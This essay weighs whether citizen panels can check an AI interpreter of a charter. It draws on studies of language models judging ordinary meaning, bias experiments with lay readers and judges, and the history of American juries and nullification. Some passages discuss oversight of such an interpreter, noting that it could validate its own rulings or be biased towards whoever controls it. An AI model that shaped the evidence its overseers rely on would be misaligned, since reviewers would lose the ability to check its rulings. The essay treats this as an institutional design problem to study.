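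Newsom thought that models could predict how ordinary people use words because their training data runs from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. In a second case that year, on whether a robber who threatens someone with a gun has "physically restrained" them, he described models more modestly as an aid alongside dictionaries. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), Judge Joshua Deahl of the D.C. Court of Appeals used a model to test whether it is common knowledge that leaving a dog in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat would harm it. In August 2026, Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* still treated it as an open question whether courts can use models in this way.

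Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, compared fifteen models' answers on 138 insurance scenarios with those already given by more than 1,300 native English speakers, about thirty for each scenario. They put every scenario to each model in nine wordings that asked the same thing, for example by reversing "yes or no" to "no or yes" or by asking whether the customer was *not* covered. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same answer in all nine wordings. Three models gave the same answer to every scenario under the plainest wording.

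The best model, GPT-4, did better than those headline figures suggest. It gave the same answer in at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 scenarios, and some of the wordings contained double negatives that confuse people too. After the researchers calibrated GPT-4's answers to the human data, the answers matched the majority view 83% of the time, against 61% for a rule that always answered "covered". But GPT-4 could still be badly wrong. In one scenario, an artist fills a bath with paint, the bath cracks, and her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured cover.

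GPT-4 dates from 2023, and most of the other models were small or had little training beyond the basic kind. Larger models matched people better, so current ones may come much closer. Purushothama and colleagues also warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords a question until the model gives the answer they want. A model less sensitive to wording would reduce that risk but probably not eliminate it.

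A better match would not solve a problem that *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* raises. Asking a model for the ordinary meaning assumes that one correct answer exists. A judge who asks a model whether a canoe is a vehicle may get a confident yes or no, whereas a poll of 100 people would show an even split. The split is more useful to a reviewer because it shows that the ruling falls in Hart's penumbra and that neither reading clearly departs from the charter.

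### When the interpreter supplies the evidence

In these American cases the judge and the model were separate, and the judge could ignore the model's answer. An AI interpreter may fill both roles. Suppose it must decide whether automated scanning is a "search". It estimates how ordinary readers use the word, reports that most would not call scanning a search, and allows the scan. Lay reviewers then receive the ruling with that report. If they rely on the report to judge whether the ruling fits ordinary meaning, they are checking the interpreter's conclusion against the interpreter's own premise, and the ruling will pass.

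This could happen without deception, because whatever in the interpreter's training led it to misread the clause could also lead it to misjudge how readers understand it. A second model trained on much the same writing may be little more help than a copy of the first.

Asking people directly avoids this first circle. An institution could give a fresh sample of readers the clause and the facts of selected cases before the interpreter published its ruling, without showing them the interpreter's reasoning. The insurance data suggest this is practical for a few hundred cases, though clearly not for all. Asking people directly would not avoid the slower circle, in which they learn what the charter's words mean from the interpreter.

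Drafters of a new charter could guard against that by asking several thousand people how it applies to a long list of imagined cases and storing the answers with the text, which nobody did in 1787. Later reviewers would have a dated record of what the first readers understood, including where they disagreed, and the interpreter could not have influenced it. The record would help little with technologies and disputes that nobody had imagined, and after a century or two those may be most of the hard cases. Reviewers would have to rely on living readers for those cases, and by then many of those readers may have grown up asking the interpreter what the charter means.

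## Whether lay people separate what a text says from what they want

Readers who agree on what a word means can still disagree about a ruling because they want different sides to win. A lay panel might therefore mistake what it wants for what the charter says. Researchers have tested for this mostly by keeping the legal question fixed and changing something that should not affect the answer.

### Judging a court by its result

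In an experiment reported in *Lay Judgments of Judicial Decision Making*, Simon and Scurich (2011) put 700 people in almost the position of a review panel. They showed participants three court decisions, each with one of four kinds of reasoning, and told them that each decision had followed proper legal procedure. Participants rated how acceptable the decisions were and how legitimate the judges were. They were supposed to consider how the judges had decided and ignore the outcome.

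On the whole, lay people did not separate their view of a ruling from the outcome they wanted. People who agreed with an outcome rated the judges and the decision favourably, and people who disagreed rated them unfavourably, according to the summary in Simon and Scurich (2013), *The Effect of Legal Expert Commentary on Lay Judgments of Judicial Decision Making*. Because the question was about acceptability, people might still do better at judging whether a ruling fits a text. But the result suggests that telling a panel to ignore who won, probably the most obvious instruction to give, will achieve little.

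### The same statute with the parties swapped

In *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?*, Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and five co-authors asked people to imagine they were judges and decide two cases under ambiguous statutes. The first statute banned leaving "junk" or "debris" in a national wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for migrants crossing illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers who planned to drink it while building a border fence. In the researchers' professional judgment, this difference was irrelevant to whether the containers were debris.

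Participants then answered four questions about their values. In the paper's terms, hierarchical individualists favour clear social ranks and resent collective interference, while egalitarian communitarians tend to hold the opposite view on both. The table shows the share of each group that found a violation.

| Group | Aid workers | Construction workers |
|---|---|---|
| Public, hierarchical individualists | 77% | 41% |
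| Public, egalitarian communitarians | 52% | 74% |
| Lawyers, hierarchical individualists | 40% | 33% |
| Lawyers, egalitarian communitarians | 33% | 25% |

The two camps among the public moved by 36 and 22 points, each in favour of the defendants it would be expected to like. Both camps of lawyers moved seven or eight points in the same direction. The 253 state judges mostly found no violation in either version, and their answers did not follow their values as the public's did. Law students split along the same lines as the public, but less sharply, even though all had completed at least one semester. So a weekend's legal briefing probably wouldn't turn a lay panel into neutral readers.

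In the second case, the question was whether a police officer who leaked confidential information was guilty only if the officer knew the leak was illegal. The effect on the public was weaker. When the leak helped a centre that gave information on abortion services, 52% and 53% of the two opposed camps found a violation. When it helped a religious centre that counsels women on alternatives to abortion, 60% of one camp and 39% of the other did. Among lawyers, the figure stayed between 82% and 95%.

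Despite their legal training, the judges divided over climate change and the legalisation of marijuana much as the public did. Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional experience protects judges from this bias only when they are reasoning about law. They borrow the term "situation sense" from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who used it to mean a trained ability to see which features of a case matter.

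This is a problem for lay review in the penumbra, where the words leave room for more than one reading. Neither dictionaries nor grammar settled either case, so people's sympathies could influence their answers. The experiment did not test whether people deny plain words when they dislike the result, which is the risk with the fraud ruling. Sympathy also didn't dictate the answers, since a bare majority of egalitarian communitarians still found against the aid workers.

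The lawyers' agreement is also less impressive if it came from conventions of their trade, such as the idea that ignorance of the law is usually no excuse. A charter written for ordinary readers might not include those conventions. Every participant answered alone, without the evidence and discussion that a panel would have.

### The letter of a rule and the character of the rule-breaker

Other researchers have used everyday rules, whose words are clearer. Struchiner, Rodríguez Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) found in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* that participants give the words of a rule the most weight, but their judgments also track whether they think the person did something blameworthy. People might depart from the words to serve the rule-maker's purpose or to serve their own morals.

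*Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023) separated what a rule says from what readers want by inventing rules with bad purposes. In one scenario, a king sets a speed limit of 30 km/h either to make the roads safer or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. The 127 participants, students in an introductory law course in Ireland, rated on a seven-point scale whether somebody had violated each rule. Cases that broke only the words scored 4.55 whether the purpose was good or bad. Cases that kept to the words but defeated the purpose scored 3.96 if the purpose was good and 2.30 if it was bad. So the students gave weight to a purpose mainly when they approved of it.

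In the second experiment, 168 students considered four rules, such as a ban on dogs in restaurants. In one case a blind person brings in a well-behaved guide dog and is either kind or cruel to it, though this has no bearing on the ban. When someone had broken only the words of a rule, the average rating across the four rules was 2.60 if the person was otherwise blameless, well on the "no violation" side of the scale, and 4.37 if the person was blameworthy. But blame had no significant effect when the person had violated only the rule's purpose, for instance by bringing in a misbehaving monkey.

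Perhaps the students called something a violation only because they had no other way to express disapproval. The third experiment, with 213 online workers, therefore asked separately whether someone had broken the rule and whether they had done wrong. It also specified that the imaginary country's constitution gave the legislature unlimited power, so that participants would not assume immoral laws were invalid there. Blame still affected judgments of violation, but less than it had among the students. When someone had broken only the rule's wording, blame raised the average violation rating from 4.06 to 4.74. Asking separate questions may have caused some of the reduction, but the participants and instructions had also changed.

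These experiments concern people's conduct, not courts' rulings, so applying them to an interpreter involves some guesswork. If the results carry over, lay reviewers would be more likely to excuse a popular ruling that breaks the charter's words than to condemn an unpopular one that follows them. That would make them poorly suited to catching the fraud ruling, but fairly unlikely to accuse the interpreter falsely over the kidnapping.

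*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey experiment at 15 sites in different countries and cultures, which found a widespread tendency to prefer a rule's letter to its spirit. Its strength varied markedly between sites because moral judgments mattered more at some than at others. Legal experts were more inclined than lay people to set their moral judgments aside.

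However, lay people do not simply equate a law's purpose with what they think is good. *Purposes in Law and in Life* reports four experiments in which lay people and lawyers did not equate a law's purpose with either its makers' original intentions or the morally best aim it could serve. A panel can therefore probably say what a clause is for without just stating its own preferences, even if those preferences influence what it does next.

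### Understanding the question

The rules in these experiments were a sentence or two long, and real legal texts are much harder to read. *Even laypeople use legalese* compared laws with six other kinds of English in a collection of 59 million words and found much more complex sentences in the laws. It also reports that both lawyers and lay people struggle to understand legal documents, and suggests that drafters could simplify them without losing content. The convoluted style may survive because it signals authority.

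This has an obvious application to a panel's instructions. *Jury Decision Making* (Bornstein, 2011), a review of psychological research, treats jury instructions as one of the procedures that such research can inform. Simplifying the charter is riskier than simplifying the instructions. Rewriting "search a person's private messages" as "read a person's private messages" already decides that the clause doesn't cover automated scanning, in which no human reads the messages. Panels should get plain instructions and the clause in its original wording, and a short quiz before the vote would show whether they had understood both.

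Jurors at least seem willing to try to separate what a text says from what they want. *Making legal sense* (2025) reports that jurors in Argentina described their own contribution as common sense, in contrast to bureaucratic law, yet took the law's promise of formality and predictability more seriously than legal professionals did. This evidence comes from jurors' own accounts, and people can sincerely believe they followed the law even when they were swayed by who the defendant was.

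### Rating a machine judge

People may also judge a ruling by who made it. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which participants generally saw machine judges as less fair than human ones, though in some circumstances they thought a robot court no less fair. Innovation Origins, a news site, describes what appears to be the same research, with about 6,000 American adults. Participants rated human judges 4.4 out of 7 for procedural fairness and AI judges slightly lower. The gap narrowed when the AI judge offered a hearing and more interpretable decisions.

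Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. This third arrangement narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. It closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants, but not across the whole sample.

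Fairness ratings like these measure acceptability, and they did not depend on whether the human checked anything. That is a concern for every scheme in which citizens review an interpreter, because a panel that approved everything might still make people more comfortable with the interpreter's rulings. An institution that tracked only public confidence would then conclude that the panel was working.

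### Are professionals any better?

Defenders of lay review can reply that judges are swayed too. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, review a wide range of experiments and field studies and conclude that several factors outside the law affect judges, including the demographic characteristics of judges and litigants. Judges also rely heavily on intuition. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, emotive descriptions did not bias judges and attorneys, but both groups still rated intentional harm as worse than the same harm done by accident.

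Judges also openly depart from the letter of the law. Irish law required citizenship applicants to have had a year's "continuous residence" before applying. In a case that Flanagan and colleagues describe, the High Court held in 2019 that even a day trip abroad would break it. The Court of Appeal called this "overly literal" and allowed up to six weeks of foreign travel. A lay reviewer who would let the guide dog into the restaurant is doing something similar, so it would be odd to call the reviewer unfaithful to the text while approving of the appeal judges' decision.

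I still don't think the reply does much to support lay panels. Kahan's judges resisted cultural allegiance, while the judges in the war-crimes experiment gave way to sympathy, so professional training may protect against one pressure but not the other. Lay people seem vulnerable to both. The evidence about judges does undermine the idea of simply handing the review to professionals, especially when the ruling concerns someone very likeable or very unpleasant.

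### Better ways of asking

If telling people to ignore the result does not work, an institution could change what it asks them and when. Some of these changes have experimental support.

Courts that use special verdicts already ask jurors separate questions. A charter panel most needs to separate "Does the clause allow this?" from "Do you want this to happen?", so that members can record disapproval without having to call the ruling a misreading. In Flanagan's third experiment, the closest test of this approach, blame still affected answers about the rule, so separate questions are worth asking but don't solve the problem.

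Giving people time seems to help as well. In a later experiment, Flanagan and colleagues made some of their 359 participants answer within four seconds and forced others to wait. Those who had to hurry departed further from the literal words than those who had time to reflect. The rules were simple, such as no shoes in the house, and nobody knows whether a night's sleep would likewise bring people closer to the text of a charter.

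A less obvious remedy is to reward agreement. Hannikainen and colleagues rewarded pairs of participants for giving the same answer without communicating, and this made them follow a rule's literal meaning more closely. When people's moral views differ, the literal meaning is the easiest answer to agree on. But this might fail for the fraud ruling because nearly everybody wants the scan, so two reviewers trying to match each other could settle on the popular answer as easily as the literal one.

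Reviewers could also read the clause and answer a question about it before they learn who wins. Kahan's results do not test this, but they suggest it would help, since people cannot favour a party they don't know about. However, the facts that reveal the sympathetic party are sometimes legally relevant, and without them reviewers may not be answering the same question the interpreter decided.

Reversed pairs are better supported, at least as a way of detecting bias. The fraud and tax rulings make a good pair because in both, an authority searches messages without a warrant and claims a grave need. If one group of reviewers sees the fraud case, another sees the tax case, and only the first group finds that the clause allows the search, the difference probably comes from what the reviewers want.

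An institution has to make the comparison within each camp. In the littering case, the two camps moved in opposite directions, so the public as a whole moved by only about 15 points. By the usual statistical conventions, an institution would need about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 36-point shift in a camp that makes up a quarter of the sample, and nearly 600 to detect a 22-point shift. A panel of twelve is far too small for this purpose.

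Lawyers usually propose written reasons as the remedy, but the evidence for them is weak. The reasons that judges wrote in the war-crimes experiment did not reveal what had moved them, and lay reviewers' reasons would probably be no more revealing. The interpreter's own reasons could also mislead a panel. In *The Message or the Messenger* (2025), mock jurors read different explanations of the same expert conclusion. Although the content was materially the same, a more satisfying explanation made the expert seem more expert, and this predicted verdicts in line with the testimony. An interpreter that writes well could have the same effect on a panel even when it has misread the clause.

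### A protocol for one ruling

Suppose a panel of about a dozen people must judge the fraud ruling. The following procedure combines the remedies above.

1. Members take a short quiz on their instructions, then review two practice rulings whose answers the charter's drafters settled in advance. One is a popular misreading and the other an unpopular but faithful ruling. This is conjecture, but it would give the institution a rough idea of the panel's weaknesses.
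2. Each member reads the original clause and answers alone: "May a public authority search people's private messages without a warrant if the need is grave?" The question leaves out the pensioners, the fraudsters and the interpreter. Members may answer yes, no, or that the clause doesn't settle it. Hiding the parties is a reasonable inference from Kahan's experiment, but still conjecture.
3. Members answer again the next day. The benefit of reflection rests on evidence, though only from everyday rules and much shorter delays.
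4. Members learn the facts and the outcome, but not the interpreter's reasons. They say separately whether the clause allows the scan and whether they want it to go ahead. The separate questions have some experimental support. Anyone whose reading has changed since the previous day must name the fact that changed it, which is conjecture.
5. Meanwhile, about 600 other people answer a questionnaire, half about the fraud case and half about the tax case. Kahan's experiment supports this as a test for bias. Using it to decide how far to trust a panel is conjecture.
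6. Members read the interpreter's reasons beside an equally well-written argument for the opposite reading. The danger of a persuasive explanation rests on evidence, but the idea that a rival explanation would cancel it out is conjecture.
7. Members discuss the case and vote in secret, and each writes down the words of the clause that decided the matter. This is conjecture too. It would at least expose a member who could point to no words at all.

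The institution can use the answers from step 4 to decide how much weight to give the vote. If most members want the scan and still find that the clause forbids it, their verdict deserves a lot of weight because it goes against their wishes. If they dislike a ruling and also find it unfaithful, as they might with the tax search, the institution can't tell from the vote alone which judgment came first. It would then have to rely on the questionnaire and on the answers members gave before they knew whose messages the government wanted to search.

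## When American juries judged the law, and why they stopped

Early American juries had a power close to the one a charter panel would need. For several decades after independence, judges told jurors in criminal trials that they could decide what the law meant as well as what the defendant had done. Judges later withdrew this power, and in 1895 the US Supreme Court ruled that jurors in federal courts must take the law from the judge. The dispute was over whether untrained people should have the last word on a legal text, and most of the arguments on both sides assumed a human judge.

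### A right to find the law

The most quoted statement of juries' power to judge the law comes from *Georgia v. Brailsford* (1794), a debt dispute that the Supreme Court, unusually, tried with a jury. The parties agreed on the facts, leaving only a legal question, on which the judges all agreed. Chief Justice John Jay told the jurors that courts normally decide law and juries decide facts, and that they should respect the court's opinion. He added that they still had "a right to take upon yourselves to judge of both". Roland's commentary on *State of Georgia v. Brailsford, et al* calls this the first Supreme Court case to establish the jury's right and duty to judge the law.

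Bressler (2011), in *Reconstruction and the Transformation of Jury Nullification*, cites a 1795 charge by Justice William Paterson that was similar to Jay's. She also reports that scholars almost unanimously think juries had the right to decide legal questions when the states ratified the Constitution.

Bressler calls this a right to nullify, meaning a right to refuse to apply the law as the court gives it. That definition covers two kinds of juror. One agrees with the judge about what the law says but refuses to apply it because the result seems unjust. The other, who is the only one judging fidelity, thinks the judge has misstated the law and applies what they take to be the correct version.

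The early sources mostly describe the second kind. Chapman (2015), in *The Jury's Constitutional Judgment*, quotes Justice James Wilson telling a jury in 1793 that it had to decide the law but could not decide it "as they pleased", because the law bound jurors as much as judges. An English statute of 1285 let jurors in land disputes report the facts and leave the legal question to the judges. Jurors who chose to answer the legal question themselves risked punishment for a false verdict. Punishing them for a mistake about the law would make little sense unless the law had an answer they could get wrong.

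A general verdict did not show which kind of juror had prevailed. In 1815 a Maryland man named Hodges was tried for treason because he had returned prisoners to the British army, which was holding his family hostage and threatening to destroy his town. The two judges disagreed about whether the jury could infer treasonous intent from the act alone. Justice Gabriel Duvall thought it could, but told the jurors they did not have to accept his opinion. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the other judge said this was the only remark of Duvall's he entirely agreed with.

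The jury acquitted at once. Chapman thinks Duvall was wrong about the law. If so, the jurors may have corrected a judge's misreading. But they had a second judge's opinion to rely on and a defendant almost anyone would pity, so this is weak evidence that they could have found the mistake alone.

### The exception for the Constitution

Federal judges were much less willing to let jurors decide whether a statute was constitutional, the closest parallel in this history to charter review. The Sedition Act of 1798 made it a crime to libel the government. The Republicans, then in opposition, thought Congress had no power to pass it and hoped juries would refuse to convict. At the trial of the journalist James Callender in 1800, his lawyer William Wirt argued that because the jury could consider the law, and the Constitution was law, the jury could consider the Constitution.

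Justice Samuel Chase accepted the first two steps but rejected the conclusion. According to Chapman, he reasoned that the framers had not expected juries to review statutes, that the Constitution gave judicial power to the courts, and that a handful of citizens should not override the people's elected representatives. The House of Representatives impeached Chase, partly over this trial, but the Senate acquitted him.

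Chapman prefers Chase's conclusion but concedes that Wirt's logic may have been tighter. If jurors had authority over the law, it is hard to see why the Constitution should be an exception. Chase's objection about elected representatives would also apply to a charter panel that rejected the fraud ruling, because it would be stopping a scan that an elected government wanted, but not to one that rejected the kidnapping ruling, because it would be overriding only the interpreter.

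### The retreat

In *United States v. Battiste* (1835), a capital case, Justice Joseph Story denied that jurors had any right to decide the law. The highest court in Massachusetts followed him, but Vermont's Supreme Court did not. In *State v. Croteau* (1849), a prosecution for selling spirits without a licence, the trial judge had told the jury to judge only the facts. Writing for the Vermont court, Hall defended the jury's right to decide the law and called Story's view a departure from what American jurists had long believed.

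Hall mainly objected that Story and the Massachusetts judges compared how much law judges and jurors knew but ignored the reason for having juries, which was to protect people from biased judges. In English trials for crimes against the state, he wrote, judges favoured the Crown and could "shape the law to meet the proof". A jury that had to accept the judge's version of the law would have convicted almost anyone the government accused.

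The constitutional question returned in 1851. Prosecutors had charged Robert Morris with helping Shadrach, a man whom a Virginian claimed as his slave, to escape. According to the report of the Circuit Court for Massachusetts, *United States v. Morris*, one of Morris's lawyers told the jurors that if any of them conscientiously believed the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 to be unconstitutional, their oaths required them to disregard a contrary direction from the court. Justice Benjamin Curtis stopped him, heard the argument himself and rejected it.

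Curtis's opinion contains the fullest case against the jury's right. He argued that the Constitution was supposed to have the same force everywhere, but if every jury could decide whether a statute was valid, the country would have a vast number of final courts whose disagreements nobody could correct. Officials chose jurors without asking whether they could decide legal questions. Jurors swore no oath to support the Constitution and gave no reasons for their decisions, whereas judges published their reasons and could face impeachment. "To enforce popular laws is easy," Curtis wrote. The difficulty came with locally unpopular laws, which he trusted judges more than local jurors to enforce, and the law he had in mind required people in Massachusetts to help return others to slavery.

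Jurors had the power to defy the judge, since nobody could overturn an acquittal. Curtis replied that they also had the power to ignore the evidence, and nobody thought they had a right to. His answer to Jay was weaker. He doubted that the report of the *Brailsford* charge was accurate, because its two halves seemed to contradict each other. But the two halves are consistent, since Jay described the usual division of work and then a right to depart from it.

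The Supreme Court settled the question for federal courts in *Sparf and Hansen v. United States* (1895). The second mate of the *Hesper* had disappeared at sea, and two sailors, Herman Sparf and Hans Hansen, stood trial for his murder. The jurors came back to ask the judge whether they could convict the men of manslaughter instead. They also asked whether a guilty verdict meant death, and he said it did. He told them that they had the "physical power" to return a manslaughter verdict, but that no evidence supported one and that they should take the law from the court. They convicted both men of murder. The transcript does not show whether the jurors doubted his account of the law, wanted to spare the sailors, or both.

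Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for the majority, approved the judge's instructions. He argued that American courts had already settled the principle, repeated Curtis's doubts about *Brailsford*, and reinterpreted other early statements that had favoured the jury. In his view, a manslaughter verdict would have let the jury reduce the punishment that Congress had set for murder. He also shared Curtis's worry that untrained jurors would make the law uncertain.

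Gray, dissenting in *Sparf & Hansen v. U S*, replied that the trial judge had not left a question of life or death to the jury as the Constitution required. The dissenters argued that a criminal jury should decide both the law and the facts. Bressler gives the vote as 5–4, but the headnotes to Harlan's opinion list only Gray and Justice George Shiras as dissenting on the jury's role. Two other justices dissented over a confession that had led the majority to order a new trial for Sparf.

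### Why judges took the law back

The simplest explanation is that the legal profession changed. Chapman links the jury's decline to the rise of trained judges and specialist lawyers, and to the idea that law comes mainly from legislatures. Jurors in 1760 could claim to know their community's customs as well as any judge, but jurors could not say the same of a long statute. Independence also removed one reason for defying the law, because colonial juries had resisted a distant empire they could not vote out.

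Commerce may have contributed. Merchants, lenders and insurers want to know how courts will read a contract before they sign it, and unpredictable juries make that hard. This explanation fits civil trials better than criminal ones. Chapman says judges increasingly took civil cases away from juries or ordered new trials. Hall argued that the rule confining jurors to facts had grown out of the civil practice of granting new trials. Commercial pressure could therefore have reached criminal law indirectly, though neither Chapman nor Hall shows that it did.

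Slavery clearly mattered in Morris's trial. If Curtis had ruled the other way, Northern juries could have made the Fugitive Slave Act unenforceable there. But Story had rejected the jury's right to judge the law fifteen years before Congress passed that Act, so the conflict over slavery probably reinforced a change that had already begun.

Bressler points to Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when Congress tried to protect the rights of freed slaves in the South. He argues that the framers of the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, saw jury nullification as incompatible with the new rights. Reconstruction Republicans supported laws to remove likely nullifiers from juries in the South and in Utah, where Mormons opposed the federal ban on polygamy. These laws would have excluded even some people who plausibly believed that a federal criminal statute was unconstitutional.

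This evidence explains why a generation that remembered Southern juries might distrust them, but it explains the decision in *Sparf* less well, because Bressler himself describes the Court as relying on precedents from before the Civil War. He mainly offers a better justification for the result, aimed at originalists who think courts should restore the jury's founding-era right.

### Clauses that judges interpreted

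Some states wrote the jury's power to judge the law into their constitutions, but this mostly failed to protect it from judges. Ohio's bill of rights gave jurors the right to determine the law and the facts "under the direction of the court". Curtis reported that Ohio's Supreme Court read this to mean that jurors who departed from the judge's direction and got the law wrong had failed in their duty.

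Maryland lawyers were still arguing about the principle in 1886, when Lehmayer, a member of the Baltimore bar, published *Should Juries in Criminal Cases Be Judges of the Law and Fact*. The constitutions of Georgia, Indiana and Maryland still say that criminal juries judge the law, but courts in all three states have read these provisions so narrowly that jurors there do much the same work as jurors elsewhere.

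A charter with a permanent interpreter is likely to have the same problem. If it lets a citizens' panel overrule the interpreter "on clear questions of meaning", the interpreter will have to decide which questions are clear. It could gradually shrink the panel's role through rulings that each look reasonable, as the state courts did. The charter could at least give disputes about the panel's powers to someone else.

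### Letting jurors apply the Constitution

Chapman thinks *Sparf* was right but that judges have left juries too little to do. Under his proposal, the judge would say what the Constitution means and the jury would apply it to the facts. Suppose a police officer shoots a fleeing suspect in the back and the suspect sues. The judge would explain the legal standard for excessive force, and the jury would decide whether the shooting met it. An appeals court would correct any error in the judge's explanation but uphold the verdict if a reasonable jury could have reached it.

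The historical evidence is clearer for this role than for Wirt's. Chapman finds that early judges let juries apply the Constitution's definition of treason, decide whether officers' searches were unreasonable, and set fair compensation for land the government took, even though they fought over who defined the law.

Two law professors raise the main objections. David Faigman argues that juries represent the majority and so cannot fully protect rights that exist to restrain majorities. Chapman replies that people like rights and that lay people sometimes protect them more than judges do. Michael Wells thinks that judges may apply the rules on searches better because they do it every day. But, as Chapman notes, judges mostly see searches that found something, and this may make police suspicions look more reliable than they are.

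Chapman has a better answer to Wells than to Faigman. Much of the support for rights in general could disappear when a particular right protects somebody unpopular, as in the kidnapping case. Chapman also accepts that juries are meant partly to influence constitutional law "with a measure of the jury's bias". That is reasonable if one wants constitutional law to reflect popular values, but it makes the jury's verdict harder to use as evidence of fidelity.

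His division of labour would also fail to catch the mistake in the fraud ruling. If the interpreter told a panel that the surveillance clause allows searches without a warrant in cases of grave need, the panel would decide only whether fraud against pensioners was grave enough, and would probably say yes. The mistake is in the instruction, which Chapman's jury must accept. His jury relies on an appeal court to correct such mistakes, but a permanent interpreter might have no court above it. A jury with the powers Jay described could have rejected the instruction if its members had read the clause and wanted to enforce it.

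### The same objections to reviewing a machine

Curtis's uniformity argument is weaker if the interpreter reads the charter the same way everywhere. In 1851 a jury could judge the law only for one defendant, so different juries would have applied the law differently. A panel could review the interpreter's reading, and the interpreter could then apply the corrected reading to every case. But the panel's mistakes would spread just as widely, so it would be wise to require several panels to agree. Curtis's argument is also weaker if the interpreter's rulings vary with its briefings, because there is then less uniformity to lose.

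Harlan's concern about certainty still applies. People could ask the interpreter in advance how it would rule, so they might rely on its answers more than anyone relies on a court's. They could not plan around those answers if panels could reopen any ruling at any time. A deadline for review would reduce this problem, but it could protect errors that nobody notices until the deadline has passed.

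The objection about competence is probably stronger when a machine interprets the law, since the machine would exceed jurors in legal knowledge by more than Curtis did. The objection is strongest against letting panels write the law themselves. A panel that can only require a second look needs to notice some misreadings, which it can do while knowing much less law than the machine.

Curtis's point about unpopular laws applies fully here. A machine interpreter has no neighbours to offend, and nobody can threaten it in the street, but a panel in the kidnapping case would feel all the pressure he expected local jurors to feel. This is a good reason not to let a panel replace an unpopular ruling with one it prefers.

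His confidence in judges does not transfer so easily to a machine. He trusted them because they gave public reasons and Congress could remove them. An interpreter can publish reasons, however unreliable, but no one can remove a permanent one. Hall feared judges who owed their positions to the Crown, and an interpreter could be similarly biased towards the government or company that controls its training and briefings. No second judge would sit beside it to tell the jurors it had the law wrong, as one did beside Duvall.

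## Jury nullification

After *Sparf*, federal jurors had no right to decide what the law meant, but they could still acquit someone who was plainly guilty under it. Lawyers call it nullification when jurors do this because they think a conviction would be unjust. Citizens who review an interpreter could have a similar power to block a ruling without replacing it with another reading of the charter.

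### Four reasons for one verdict

Suppose the interpreter has allowed the fraud scan, and the government prosecutes a phone company's engineer for refusing to switch it on. The judge, who must follow the interpreter, tells the jurors that the scan was lawful. Any of these juries would acquit her:

- One doubts the evidence, because she may have been on leave that day.
- One misunderstands the instructions and thinks the offence applies only to managers.
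- One thinks the interpreter misread the surveillance clause, so she had no lawful order to obey.
- One accepts the evidence, the instructions and the interpreter's reading, but will not punish somebody for protecting her customers' privacy.

A jury nullifies the law only when it accepts the facts, the interpreter's reading of the law and its application to the case, but still acquits. A jury that acquits because it rejects the interpreter's reading is instead judging whether that reading is faithful to the law.

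Diamond's *When Ethics and Empirics are Entwined* describes the narrow kind of nullification that reformers defend. The jury follows the judge's instructions, finds that the prosecution has proved every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, and only then acquits on grounds of conscience. Horowitz, Kerr and Niedermeier's *Jury Nullification* (2001) uses the word more loosely. It includes jurors whose feelings distort how they weigh the evidence, even if they don't notice, because the effect on the verdict is the same. The broader definition suits a researcher interested in trial outcomes, but not a charter review, which needs to know why the jurors acquitted.

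### Why an acquittal stands

A criminal jury normally returns a general verdict without giving reasons. The prosecution cannot charge an acquitted defendant again, and no court can reverse the acquittal, however strong the evidence. Civil juries have much less freedom. Conrad (1995), in *Jury Nullification as a Defense Strategy*, points out that judges in civil trials can direct a verdict or order a new trial, and that the rule against trying someone twice does not apply.

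Judges cannot punish jurors for their verdict. This protection dates from *Bushell's Case* (1670). A London jury had acquitted two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, of unlawful assembly, and the court fined each juror 40 marks for defying the evidence and the judge's direction on the law. According to *Jurors v. Judges in Later Stuart England* (1986), Edward Bushell and three others refused to pay. Bushell went to prison and challenged his detention before Chief Justice John Vaughan.

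In the opinion that Howell's State Trials reprints as *Case of the Imprisonment of Edward Bushell*, Vaughan held that the court had no power to fine Bushell. Jurors then came from the neighbourhood of the dispute and were assumed to have knowledge the judge might lack, such as a witness's bad reputation. A judge who did not know all the jury's evidence could not say that the jury had gone against it. Nor could he show that they had defied the law, because what the law required depended on the facts they had found. Vaughan added that juries would be useless if judges could order a verdict by threatening a fine.

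None of this gave jurors a right to reject the law. Vaughan argued that an outsider could not tell whether they had done so. He noted that a general verdict decides law and fact together, and that jurors who agree on it "may differ in the motives". Modern courts try to seat jurors who know nothing about the case, so part of his reasoning no longer applies, but the protection remains.

### A power without a right

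Jurors can nullify the law by acquitting a defendant they believe is guilty under it, although they have no legal right to do so. This power results from two rules adopted for other reasons. Acquittals are final, which protects defendants from repeated prosecution, and jurors have legal protection so that judges cannot bully them.

The leading American decision on whether judges should tell jurors about their power to nullify is *United States v. Dougherty* (1972), from the federal appeals court in Washington. Opponents of the Vietnam War faced charges of burglary and destroying property after a protest against the Dow Chemical Company. They did not deny what they had done, but wanted the judge to tell the jurors that they could acquit anyway. He refused and barred the defence from arguing the point. The appeals court upheld both decisions by two votes to one, but reversed the convictions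 because he had wrongly stopped some defendants from representing themselves.

Judge Leventhal, for the majority, accepted that juries had the power to nullify and had sometimes used it well. He compared the judge's instructions to a speed limit. Drivers exceed a limit of 60 miles an hour by 10 or 15, but they might go much faster if the sign told them to drive as fast as they thought appropriate. He argued that jurors already know from films, newspapers and history that they can depart from the instructions, and that they will do so only when they feel strongly. He also argued that explicitly inviting them to do so would make each juror personally responsible for the rule that condemns the defendant.

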